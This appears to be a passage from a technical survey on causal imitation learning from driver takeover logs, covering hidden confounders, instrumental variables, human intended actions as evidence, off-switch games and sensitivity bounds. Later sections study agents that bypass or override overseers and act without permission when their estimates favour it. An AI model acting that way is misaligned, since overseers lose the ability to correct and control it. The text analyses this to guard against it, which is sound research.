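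A takeover is a partial version of such a query, because the driver acts in a situation that the agent has reached. However, the agent gets an answer only when the driver disagrees strongly enough to take control. The log also mixes the driver's actions with the agent's. In the invented example, one gentle braking by the driver raises the probability of a slippery road from 50 to 90 per cent, while the same braking by the agent leaves it at 50. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its do(a) version as different symbols, which the takeover flag makes possible in a mixed control log. If the policy's history omits the flag, the policy cannot distinguish the driver's braking, which is evidence about the road, from the agent's, which is not.

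### Teachers who never need to find out

In a simulator, engineers can train the student to match a teacher program that reads the exact state. Swamy and colleagues list successes of this approach in self-driving, walking robots and planning around obstacles. They think their results help explain these successes, because a student that trains on its own trajectories can learn to infer what the teacher reads directly.

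But the teacher never demonstrates how to get information it already has. Suppose the car approaches a bend and the road is slippery half the time. Taking the bend at normal speed has an average penalty of 20 on a slippery road, and taking it slowly has a penalty of 2 on a dry one. The car can test its brakes on the straight beforehand, which shows whether the road is slippery and has a penalty of 0.5.

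| Policy | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Teacher with direct access to the grip | 0 |
| Student that copies the teacher's mix of speeds | 5.5 |
| Always slow | 1 |
| Test the brakes, then choose | 0.5 |

The teacher has no reason to test the brakes, so it would never tell the student to test them, however often the student asked. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Choudhury and others that a student trained interactively with access to its history converges to an approximation called QMDP. QMDP chooses the action that would be best if all uncertainty were about to disappear, so it never chooses an action just to gain information.

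Training on reward as well as on the teacher's answers can give the student a reason to test the brakes, because testing them lowers the total penalty. Restricting the teacher to information the student can recover, as *RAIL* does, should stop the student from guessing the speed at random, but by itself it gives the teacher no reason to demonstrate the test.

### Disturbances that neither party observes

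History can also mislead a learner when the hidden influence is a disturbance that the human doesn't observe either. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, describe a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in a steady wind. The recorded path swerves, and a clone may learn to swerve too, adding to the swerving that the wind already causes. Their other examples include shared control, where an assistance system alters the user's intended actions, and a car with sticky brakes.

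The agent should infer that the road is slippery and act on it, as the driver would. But the wind was not a reason for the pilot's choices, so training should remove its effect from the recorded actions.

Suppose a crosswind pushes a car sideways. Let s be the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre and a the sideways movement recorded in the next step, with negative numbers for the left. The driver tries to undo half of any offset. A gust shifts the car by u and then adds 1.5u to the next movement. Without the gust, earlier driving would have put the car at z. Then

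s = z + u

a = −0.5s + 1.5u

If z and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best straight-line prediction of a from s has a slope of

Cov(a, s) / Var(s) = (−0.5 × 2 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.25

The driver steers back towards the centre, but the clone steers further away from it. More data would not change the slope.

An instrument can recover the driver's rule. It is an observed variable that shifts the input of interest and is related to the output only through that input. Here z qualifies because it meets three conditions:

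1. It is independent of the gust.
2. It affects the movement only by changing the car's position.
3. It does change the car's position.

The slope is then E[za] / E[zs] = −0.5 / 1 = −0.5, which is the driver's rule. Economists usually have to argue at length that an instrument is valid, but Swamy's article points out that the order of events in a recorded sequence can provide a valid instrument, because a state from before the disturbance cannot depend on it.

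Swamy and colleagues use the past state as the instrument in two algorithms. DoubIL first clones the expert, then uses a simulator to generate new versions of each next state and trains a second policy to predict the recorded actions from these new states, which don't contain the gust that affected the recorded action. ResiduIL, which needs no simulator, trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from the past state, and trains the policy to make those errors unpredictable. On three simulated control tasks, both came closer to the expert's policy than cloning did.

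They also prove that the difference between the clone's action and the corrected policy's action equals the average disturbance in that state. In the crosswind example the difference is 0.75*s*, so it grows towards the edges of the lane. If the instrument is valid, engineers could map these differences to find where noise has distorted a log.

### Separating the cue from the noise

Shao and colleagues treat both kinds of hidden influence at once. Let u^o be what only the expert observes and u^ε the noise that neither party observes. The recorded action is

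a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^ε

where the noise has an average of zero and is independent of noise k or more steps earlier. Because the imitator lacks u^o, the best it can do is to average the expert's policy over what the history h_t reveals:

π_h(h_t) = E[π_E(s_t, u_t^o) | h_t]

A clone with access to the history learns something else:

E[a_t | h_t] = π_h(h_t) + E[u_t^ε | h_t]

The last term is not zero, because recent states and actions contain traces of the same noise. Shao and colleagues therefore take averages given only the older history h_(t−k), which ends k steps earlier. The older history is part of the full history, so averaging both sides gives

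E[a_t | h_(t−k)] = E[π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] + E[u_t^ε | h_(t−k)]

The older history contains no trace of the current noise, so the last term is now zero, and

E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

In the crosswind example, the gusts cancel out when averaged over all the moments that followed similar driving k steps earlier, so the policy's average action over those moments has to equal the average recorded action.

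Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the next k steps from an older history, then trains the policy on generated histories so that its actions agree with the expert's. To enforce the restriction, the second stage has to compare averages. The published pseudocode instead compares one generated action with the policy's output for one generated history, which would give the wrong slope in the crosswind example. If the model generates the action and history together, it reproduces the gust in both, and the slope is again 0.25. If it generates them separately, the slope is −0.25. Averaging over many generated positions before comparing gives the correct slope of −0.5.

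Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated version of their airline pricing example and on three simulated robots running at a changing target speed that only the expert observes. Each method learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. In ticket pricing, plain cloning and cloning with history both did little better than a random policy. ResiduIL, which removes the noise but does not infer the cue, did better than either. DML-IL did best both in ticket pricing and on the robots.

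The method needs a value for k. Shao and colleagues tested wrong values on tasks where the noise lasted 10 steps. Rewards in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert without noise gets 1.

| Value of k given to the method | Running robot | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
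| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A value that is too small lets the noise back in. On the running robot the reward halved between 6 and 5, so an engineer who reduced k gradually would get little warning. Any value above the true one keeps the instrument valid, but it weakens the instrument, because older history reveals less about the present. Shao and colleagues measure this weakness as

ν(k) = max over π of ‖π_E − π‖ / ‖E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k)]‖

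where the top is the policy's distance from the expert's and the bottom is how far it violates the restriction. They prove that ν does not fall as k grows. Suppose the effect of a car's position shrinks by 10 per cent with each step and the policy is a straight line, as in the crosswind example. Then ν is 1.1 for k = 1, 2.9 for k = 10 and 8.2 for k = 20, so the same small violation can hide an error more than seven times as large at 20 steps as at 1. In the ticket-pricing test, where demand changed over about 30 steps, DML-IL did hardly better than ResiduIL when the noise lasted 20.

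Engineers generally cannot confirm from data that a value of k is large enough, so they have to choose it from what they know about the disturbance. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that additive noise describes some fields poorly, especially healthcare. DML-IL trains only on the expert's histories, but when the policy runs alone, its history contains its own actions, and it can still treat them as the expert's. Shao and colleagues' bound on the performance loss grows with the square of the episode's length, as is usual without an expert to query.

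### Noisy measurements as proxies

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider a car that gives imperfect signs of the road's grip, such as wheel slip or traction control activating. A policy cloned from the expert can use these proxies, but its choices become unreliable if the next car's sensors respond differently. Their method, CausIL, uses the proxies in training, but the finished policy does not use them. For each observed state s, CausIL estimates how often the expert would take each action if someone set the state to s and the grip varied as it does in the whole population. The policy then takes the action the expert would take most often.

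The estimate needs two recorded variables related to the grip, and Bo and Ghassami use the noisy measurement and the previous state. Suppose 20 per cent of roads are slippery and a warning light comes on in 24 per cent of all cases. Among cars now travelling at a particular speed, the log shows:

| Previous speed | Warning light on | Driver brakes gently |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45% | 50% |
| The same | 17% | 18% |

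Cars that have just slowed down are more likely to be on a slippery road, so both rates are higher in the first row. If the first row gets a weight of 0.25 and the second 0.75, the warning rate is 24 per cent, as in the population. Under the paper's assumptions, weights that match the population's warning rate also match its distribution of grip, so the same weights give the rate of gentle braking, 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 18 = 26 per cent. This is the rate expected from a driver who brakes gently on 90 per cent of slippery roads and 10 per cent of dry ones. The analyst did not need to know how accurate the light was or how many roads were slippery.

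In matrix form, the calculation is

P(action if the state is set to s) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W)

where A is the action, W the measurement and Z the previous state. The inverse exists only if the two proxies distinguish between all the values of the hidden cue.

Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on vital signs from real intensive-care patients. The dataset does not include treatment decisions, so they simulated them, using blood lactate as the hidden cue. When they changed the error in the lactate measurements after training, the clone that relied on those measurements got much worse, while CausIL stayed stable. CausIL also did better than the clones when the test patients had longer stays and more often had high lactate.

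CausIL gains this stability by averaging over the hidden cue, rather than trying to infer it for the current episode as DML-IL does. In the example, most drivers brake normally at that speed, so the policy brakes normally on every road, including the slippery ones. When a rare cue signals danger, as a siren does, the most common action is wrong exactly when the cue is present.

### How well takeovers fit the assumptions

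These methods suit long stretches of human control with smooth actions and slowly changing conditions. A driver who takes over on an icy road and steers for several minutes provides that kind of data. The siren junction does not:

| Method | Result at the siren junction |
|---|---|
| Querying the overseer on the agent's own drives | The history is the same with and without a siren, so the agent learns the average answer |
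| Older history as an instrument (DML-IL) | It can remove noise, but the policy still averages over sirens |
| Proxy measurements (CausIL) | The previous camera view is unrelated to the siren, so the matrix has no inverse |

Swamy and colleagues, in their paper on unobserved contexts, make the related point that collecting more history can't improve a learner's estimate of a cue that changes during an episode and affects the observations for only one step. DML-IL could create a new danger because it predicts an average action. If the overseer brakes at full force in 13.5 per cent of approaches, the policy would brake at 13.5 per cent of full force at every green light.

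Other traffic can provide some evidence. Suppose the cars ahead slow down in 60 per cent of approaches with a siren and 10 per cent of those without. When they slow down, the probability of a siren rises from 10 to 40 per cent. A policy with access to the last few seconds could use this evidence, but there would be none at an empty junction.

Additive noise is also a poor model of the decision to take over, because that decision is either yes or no. Nervousness might raise the chance of a takeover from 5 to 15 per cent at a quiet junction, but it cannot add 10 points when a pedestrian steps out and the driver is already certain to brake, so its effect depends on the situation. Additive noise suits braking force better because force is continuous, although force cannot fall below zero.

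Selecting takeover rows also biases the noise. A driver's nervousness may average out over a whole drive, but the driver takes over more often when nervous, so the average noise in the takeover rows is above zero. This violates the restriction that DML-IL relies on. The rows without a takeover can't correct the bias because they contain the agent's actions, not the driver's.

Nervousness can also last much longer than a gust of wind. If a driver stays nervous for an hour, k has to cover 18,000 steps (at five steps a second), and driving from an hour ago barely predicts the car's present position. Older events may also influence the driver directly. After a near miss, a driver may watch the car more closely for the rest of the day. The older history then affects later takeovers without passing through the current state, which violates the second condition for an instrument.

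Before choosing a method, engineers can sort takeovers by how long the cue lasted. If the driver says the cue was ice, fog or worn brakes, the rest of the drive probably contains evidence of it. If it was a siren or a shout, the driver's reaction may be the only trace in the log.

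## Using the human's intended action as evidence of the hidden cue

The car can use the overseer's reaction as evidence of a siren, even when it has no other evidence. At the invented junction, a siren is audible in 67 per cent of the approaches in which the overseer wants to stop, but in only 1.2 per cent of the others. A car that was told the overseer's intended action before choosing its own could therefore respond to most sirens without a microphone.

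The intended action is what the human would do if left alone. If it depends on the hidden cue, it can be useful evidence of that cue even when the human chooses badly.

### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Without realising it, gamblers choose between them according to whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. The machines have sensors that detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chance of winning to exploit these habits. The four situations below are equally common.

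| Gambler | Lights | Natural choice | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The law requires a winning rate of at least 30 per cent. Inspectors send gamblers to machines at random and find that each machine pays out 30 per cent of the time. Gamblers who follow their own inclination win only 15 per cent of the time on either machine. Both rates are the same for the two machines, so neither gives a reason to prefer one. But gamblers who notice which machine they are about to play, and then play the other, win 45 per cent of the time, which is the best that even someone who knew about the drink and the lights could do.

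The inspectors' experiment estimates E[Y | do(a)], the average outcome Y of action a. Bareinboim and his co-authors instead choose the action a that maximises

E[Y_a | x′]

where x′ is the intended action and Y_a is the outcome if the final action is a. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such a policy as π(x | x′). This looks circular, because the input and the output are both choices of the same action, but x′ is what the person was about to do and x is what actually happens.

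When there are only two actions, an analyst can calculate the result of going against the intention from data that already exist:

E[Y_a | x′] = (E[Y | do(a)] − E[Y | a] P(a)) / P(x′)

For the casino, this is (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45. At the junction, the risk of proceeding when the overseer wants to stop is (0.05 − 0.0058 × 0.865) / 0.135, or 33 per cent. The 0.05 is the risk of always proceeding, which engineers would have to measure in a simulator or on a closed track.

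With more than two actions, the formula no longer separates the different intentions. Experimenters then have to interrupt people just before they act, record what they were about to do, and assign the action at random.

In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm that ignored gamblers' intentions had about 150 fewer wins than the best possible player. A version that took the intention as an input fell 11 wins short, and one that also started with records of how often gamblers won by following their own choices fell about 1 win short.

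### A physician who does worse than chance

The physician in Zhang and Bareinboim's simulated clinic takes account of the patient's mood and economic circumstances, which the agent cannot observe, but makes poor use of them. The settings of the simulation give these chances of a good health score at each visit:

| Hormone level | Physician's choice | Choice that ignores the physician | Opposite of the physician's choice |
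|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 55% | 85% |
| High | 15% | 45% | 75% |

Zhang and Bareinboim use the term "counterfactual agent" for an agent that receives the human's intended action before it acts. In the clinic example, this agent's best policy is always to do the opposite of what the physician intends. In a version where the agents had to learn how the clinic worked, counterfactual agents earned an average reward of about 79. An agent that didn't receive the physician's intention earned 50, random treatment earned 49, and the physician earned 19.

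They also prove that the best policy with the intended action is never worse than the best policy without it, because an agent that receives the intention can ignore it and use any policy that was available before. The agent can also copy the human, so its best policy is at least as good as the human's. This guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, so an agent that learns from limited data could still do worse with the extra input, for example by fitting coincidences.

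In the clinic, the hidden variables at one visit do not directly affect later visits. The agent can therefore treat the intention as one more observed variable and use standard planning methods. If a hidden cue lasts, as a slippery road does, the agent also has to combine evidence from earlier steps.

### When the intention adds nothing

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the human's intention adds nothing if it depends only on variables the agent observes. They also describe human advice as indispensable whenever the human has some information about the hidden state, but this goes further than their proof, and a toy problem from Wang and colleagues is a counterexample.

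In the problem described earlier, the reward depends on the action, an observed variable S and a hidden variable U. Wang and colleagues use the term "super-policy" for the best policy that uses both S and the human's action. The table gives average rewards, and the rows for 0.2 and 0.4 come from their general formula.

| Chance that the human's action differs from U | Human | Best policy using S alone | Super-policy |
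|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A human who is always wrong about U is as useful as one who is always right. At 0.4, the human's action still depends on U, but too weakly to change the best decision. Wang and colleagues prove that, with two actions, the super-policy beats the standard one only if the best action in some observed situation depends on what the human intended. So a positive result from ExpertTest, which detects hidden information in people's decisions, doesn't guarantee that an agent would benefit from using those decisions.

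With the earlier penalties of 1 for a stop and 100 for a collision, the best policy at the junction is to do whatever the overseer intends. If the collision penalty were above 173, the car should stop regardless of what the overseer intends, because the overseer misses a tenth of the sirens. That threshold is low only because sirens are so common at this junction. If only one approach in 1,000 had a siren, the threshold would be about 19,000.

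One person's intention can be useless alone but useful when combined with another person's. Forney and Bareinboim (2019), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, give an example with two drugs that each cure 70 per cent of patients in a randomised trial. One physician chooses based on the patient's economic status and whether the patient has asked for a particular drug. Both drugs still cure 70 per cent of patients, whichever one this physician intends to give. A second physician considers only economic status, and using that physician's intention raises the cure rate to 72.5 per cent. Using both intentions raises it to 77.5 per cent, because together they reveal both hidden facts. The intention of a silent second overseer could help a car in the same way.

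### Limiting how often the agent asks

Asking a human at every step may be impractical, so Zhang and Bareinboim also consider an agent that can use the physician's advice only a fixed share of the time and must choose when to ask.

| Share of time with advice | Total reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,162 | 0% |
| At most 10% | 13,023 | 11% |
| At most 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
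| At most 90% | 18,736 | 88% |
| Unlimited | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is roughly proportional to the amount of advice. This is expected in the clinic, where advice adds 30 percentage points at either hormone level, so the agent can't gain more by choosing when to ask. A car should be able to gain more per question, since it doesn't need to ask at a red light. At the junction, asking lowers the average penalty from 1 to 0.635, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for each question is below 0.365.

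### What researchers have to randomise or assume

Ordinary records and an ordinary randomised trial are enough to calculate the value of going against the human when there is one decision with two possible actions, but not when there are several decisions in a row. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Laurendeau and colleagues explain this for medical treatment, where neither source includes patients whose first treatment was chosen by a doctor and whose later treatment was randomised.

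They also doubt that doctors will keep giving useful answers once an algorithm makes the decisions. Doctors who cannot act on their choices have little reason to think them through, and their answers may become less reliable after the algorithm has overruled them several times.

The proposed solution is an initiation regime, in which the doctor treats the patient normally until a switching point that can differ between patients. An algorithm then takes over and uses the doctor's earlier choices as evidence. The best initiation regime is at least as good, on average, as either the doctor alone or the best algorithm that uses only the recorded history. Using the doctor's intentions at every step could be better still but requires more data. The table shows which study designs provide enough information, and how many groups each would need for two successive decisions between two treatments.

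| Design | Groups | Best initiation regime | Best use of every intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records plus an ordinary trial | 5 | No | No |
| Doctors treat patients until a random moment, when the patients enter a trial | 7 | Yes | No |
| Researchers record the doctor's intention at each step, then randomise the treatment | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the doctor's own choice is one of the random options | 9 | Yes | Yes |

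The third design needs no more groups than an ordinary trial, but it relies on doctors to state intentions that don't affect the treatment. The fourth gives doctors a reason to answer carefully, because the patient may receive the treatment the doctor chooses.

Laurendeau and colleagues tested initiation regimes on synthetic data about back pain. With the second design, the average score was 9.80 for doctors, 9.88 for the algorithm and 10.10 for the initiation regime. After they changed how the hidden variable interacted with treatment, the scores were 8.64, 10.55 and 11.23. The real scale stops at 10, so the sizes of these gains can't be taken literally. They also cite a 1998 trial in which a computer chose doses of blood thinners, although doctors chose the doses for the first three weeks for 79 per cent of the patients in the computer group. That group came closer to the target level of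 clotting than the standard-care group, but the trial did not test how much the doctors' early choices contributed.

An initiation regime could work well on a slippery road, where the first few times the driver brakes provide evidence about the rest of the drive. It would not help with sirens, because the driver's earlier actions contain no information about the next siren.

Researchers who cannot run such trials need other assumptions. Wang and colleagues use recorded proxies for the hidden variable, and Bo and Ghassami use noisy measurements in a similar way. Laurendeau and colleagues also show how to use instruments. If none of these assumptions is credible, analysts can only bound the possible gain and defer to the human where the bounds don't show which choice is better.

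### Why an agent might defer to an unexplained correction

An overseer who brakes for no visible reason may have made a mistake or may have heard a siren. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot should let a human make that decision. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the human, with 0 for switching off. A human who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action only if U is not negative, so waiting is worth

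E[max(U, 0)]

This is never less than E[U], the value of acting immediately, or 0, the value of switching off. It is greater than both if U could be either positive or negative. The game mainly concerns uncertainty about what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the human may also know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't, as at the siren junction.

The result depends on a connection between the human's choice and U. If the robot treats the human as a source of random shutdowns, waiting never looks better than the best alternative. A learner that misreads a takeover log can make this mistake. Suppose it accepts the log's 0.58 per cent as the risk of proceeding and regards the overseer's stops as random. With the usual penalties, these are the values of its options compared with stopping:

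| Option | Learner's estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without waiting | 0.42 | −4 |
| Let the overseer decide | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

The learner correctly estimates the value of letting the overseer decide but greatly overestimates the value of proceeding alone, because the overseer's past takeovers make the risk look smaller than it is. A rational agent with these estimates would bypass the overseer.

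Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who make mistakes. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. An agent has more reason to wait for the human when the agent is more uncertain and the human is more reliable.

An agent may also have information that the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0.

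| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, since the code is worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 should accept, so the overall average is 1. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational human and shared goals, the best assistant sometimes acts without permission.

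If the assistant could state the type of code, the human would make the right choice in all four cases and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the human without loss. More limited communication can make the best agent defer less, and so can giving the human more information.

They also prove that an agent can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the human already knows. A car roughly meets this condition if it has only a camera view of the road the driver is watching. If its laser scanner detects a cyclist in the dark, the car has information the driver lacks and should show the driver what it detected. These results assume that asking the human carries no penalty, there is only one decision, and the human always chooses rationally.

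The counterfactual agent in the clinic uses the physician's intended action as evidence of the hidden cue, then does the opposite of what the physician intends. This is safe only if the reward is correct, and Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the human and the agent have the same reward. If an overseer brakes to avoid splashing pedestrians, and the reward ignores splashing, the agent could learn to override the overseer. Engineers could guard against this by letting the agent stop when the overseer would proceed, but never proceed when the overseer wants to stop. This rule would not reduce the reward at the junction, where the best policy always stops when the overseer wants to.

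It also matters whether the overseer is still there after training. If the car can't observe the overseer's intended action, its best option is to stop every time, no matter how long it trained with an overseer. A company that removes its safety drivers therefore needs another source of the information they supplied, such as a microphone.

### Collecting intentions in practice

A takeover shows what the overseer intended, but the absence of one is weaker evidence. Suppose the overseer at the junction isn't watching in 20 per cent of approaches, and so never takes over in them. The risk of a collision in approaches without a takeover rises from 0.58 to 1.6 per cent, so the average penalty for proceeding is 1.6. The car should then stop even when the overseer does nothing. With these penalties, the same is true whenever the overseer is inattentive in more than about 8 per cent of approaches.

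Engineers could instead ask the overseer to press "stop" or "proceed" before each junction. The answer has to arrive early enough for the car to use it, and an overseer who has to answer constantly may stop thinking about the question.

People may also change their intentions after seeing the agent's plan. An overseer who sees "proceed" on the dashboard may assume that the car has checked for ambulances. Engineers can avoid this by recording the overseer's intention before they display the plan. They can measure the effect in a simulator by showing the plan first in a random half of approaches and comparing the intentions recorded in the two halves.

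The agent's use of the answers can change them too. If the physician in the clinic noticed that the agent always did the opposite, they could start naming the opposite of the drug they intended. The agent would then give the treatment the physician wanted, and the chance of a good health score would fall from 85 to 25 per cent for patients with a low hormone level. After deployment, engineers therefore need to keep checking how well stated intentions predict outcomes.

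They should also record who gave each answer. If a driver who misses half the sirens says "proceed", the collision risk is still 2.8 per cent and the car should stop, whereas the risk is 0.58 per cent when the usual overseer says it.

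## Bounding the error when the hidden cue cannot be recovered

Most existing logs record neither the hidden cue nor what the overseer intended, so analysts cannot calculate the true risk from them. They can still estimate how wrong an estimate might be through sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cue influenced people's actions and compute the range of values a policy could have within that limit. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) recommends basing decisions on the worst value in the range.

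### The marginal sensitivity model

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far a hidden cue can shift the odds of an action. The odds are the probability of the action divided by the probability of not taking it. Let e be the nominal propensity of the logged action and p its true propensity, which also depends on the cue. The model assumes

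1/L ≤ [p / (1 − p)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ L

With L = 1 there is no hidden influence, and larger values allow more. An analyst who knew p would weight each row by 1/p. That weight exceeds 1 by exactly the odds against the action, so under the model the correct weight w must satisfy

1 + (1/L)(1/e − 1) ≤ w ≤ 1 + L(1/e − 1)

At the invented junction, e is 0.865 for proceeding, and collisions make up 0.5 per cent of all logged approaches. Giving every collision the largest allowed weight produces the highest collision rate that an unsupervised car could have:

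| L | Largest weight | Highest possible collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.58% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.66% |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.89% |
| 10 | 2.56 | 1.3% |
| 58 | 10.05 | 5.0% |

With a limit of 5, the siren can multiply or divide the odds of proceeding by at most five, and the resulting range misses the true rate of 5 per cent by a wide margin. The odds of proceeding are 6.4 to 1 across all approaches and 1 to 9 when there is a siren, so the siren changes the odds by a factor of about 58.

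The required limit, L, grows as the overseer stops for sirens more reliably. It would have to be 9.5 for an overseer who stops for half the sirens and about 590 for one who stops for 99 per cent of them. No finite limit is large enough for an overseer who never misses a siren. Modest limits suit cues that only slightly influence people's decisions, but not the cues safety drivers respond to, because their job is to act on danger reliably.

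Analysts can also do without a limit. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a range that needs only the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The overseer stopped the car in 13.5 per cent of approaches. If none of those would otherwise have ended in a collision, the risk of always proceeding is 0.5 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 14 per cent. The true risk is certainly within this range, but with the earlier penalties, the average penalty for proceeding could be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 per approach. The penalty for stopping is 1, so the range does not settle whether stopping or proceeding is better.

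### Learning a policy that is safe within the limit

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses the weight limits to choose a policy. The method looks for the policy with the largest advantage over a baseline, such as current medical practice, when the weights are as unfavourable as the limits allow. If no policy has an advantage in that worst case, the method keeps the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that if L is large enough to cover the true weights, the learned policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the data grow.

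Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy. An observational study had suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 per cent, but researchers stopped the treatment arm of a parallel randomised trial early because heart disease had become dangerously common. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an artificial benefit from treatment, and they varied the size of that benefit. When it was moderate, a standard method did worse than treating nobody, while the robust method did better for some values of L. When it was large, the standard method did better than the robust one, which left too many women untreated.

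The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of L. If the baseline at the junction is to stop every time, the method keeps stopping once L exceeds 6.4, because proceeding could then have a loss above 1. This is the right decision for a car that has to act alone. If the baseline is to proceed, the method keeps proceeding for any L, because the log is always consistent with proceeding having a loss of only about 0.5. The guarantee holds in both cases, but in the second it means only that the car will do no worse than one that collides in 5 per cent of approaches.

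### How the range widens over several decisions

The weight for a sequence of actions is the product of the weights for its steps. If every action has a nominal propensity of one half, the largest possible weight at each step is L times the smallest. Over ten steps with L = 2, the largest possible weight for the sequence is 1,024 times the smallest.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with an example in which the actions do nothing. A hidden coin toss sets the reward to 1 or 0 and also makes one of two actions slightly more likely at every step. The paper uses a related limit, which caps the ratio between the odds of an action under any two values of the hidden cue. With that limit at 2, the probability of the first action at each step is 59 per cent if the reward is 1 and 41 per cent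 if it is 0. The reward is then 1 in 97 per cent of sequences in which the person chose the first action ten times running, but in only 3 per cent of those in which they chose the second action ten times running. Even with unlimited data, an analyst would conclude that the first action is far better.

Namkoong and colleagues obtain useful bounds by assuming that the hidden cue affects only one decision, at a known step. In their simulated sepsis patients, unrecorded illnesses influence the first decision about antibiotics, and staff then follow standard protocols. The bounds showed that giving antibiotics at the start was better as long as the assumed limit on the cue's influence was below 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides the final weight by the limit, supported that conclusion only up to 1.75. Beyond about ten steps, too few recorded patients had followed the policies being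 evaluated for reliable estimates.

A takeover fits this assumption if the hidden cue affects only the decision to take control and the driver then steers using only what the camera can also see. A siren that keeps sounding would probably affect the later steering too.

The range widens more slowly if the hidden cue is drawn afresh at every step. On the earlier drive across ten junctions, with L = 5, the possible collision rate is 0.52 to 0.89 per cent at each junction and 5.0 to 8.6 per cent overall, so the range grows roughly in proportion to the number of junctions. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses this assumption to bound the value of policies over a fixed number of steps. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives bounds for tasks with no fixed end. *Confounding-Robust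 Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) shows that, under the same assumption, the sensitivity model turns the task into a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities within set limits. These results do not apply to a slippery road, because it influences the driver's choices throughout the drive.

### Imitation and deep reinforcement learning

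Bounds can also show when imitation has no guarantee. Ruan and colleagues prove that if a hidden cue can affect both the reward and the next state, any log in which every combination of logged values has some probability is consistent with a world where no policy matches the expert. Suppose an expert chooses each of two actions half the time and earns 0.8 on average with either. Each action might earn nothing whenever the expert would have chosen the other. In that case, every policy without the expert's information earns 0.4 on average.

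Ruan and colleagues offer one algorithm for cues that affect only the reward and another for cues that affect only the next state. The first minimises the imitator's largest possible shortfall relative to the expert. If that shortfall is zero or less, the policy is guaranteed to at least match the expert. An imitator can achieve this by reaching good states more often than the expert did. At a single junction there are no later states to reach, so the guarantee is unavailable.

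In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) apply bounds without a limit L to video games. They assume that rewards stay within a known range and that the hidden influence is drawn afresh at each step. Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, learns only from a demonstrator's play. For the action the demonstrator took, it uses the recorded reward and next state, as the standard DQN algorithm does. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state.

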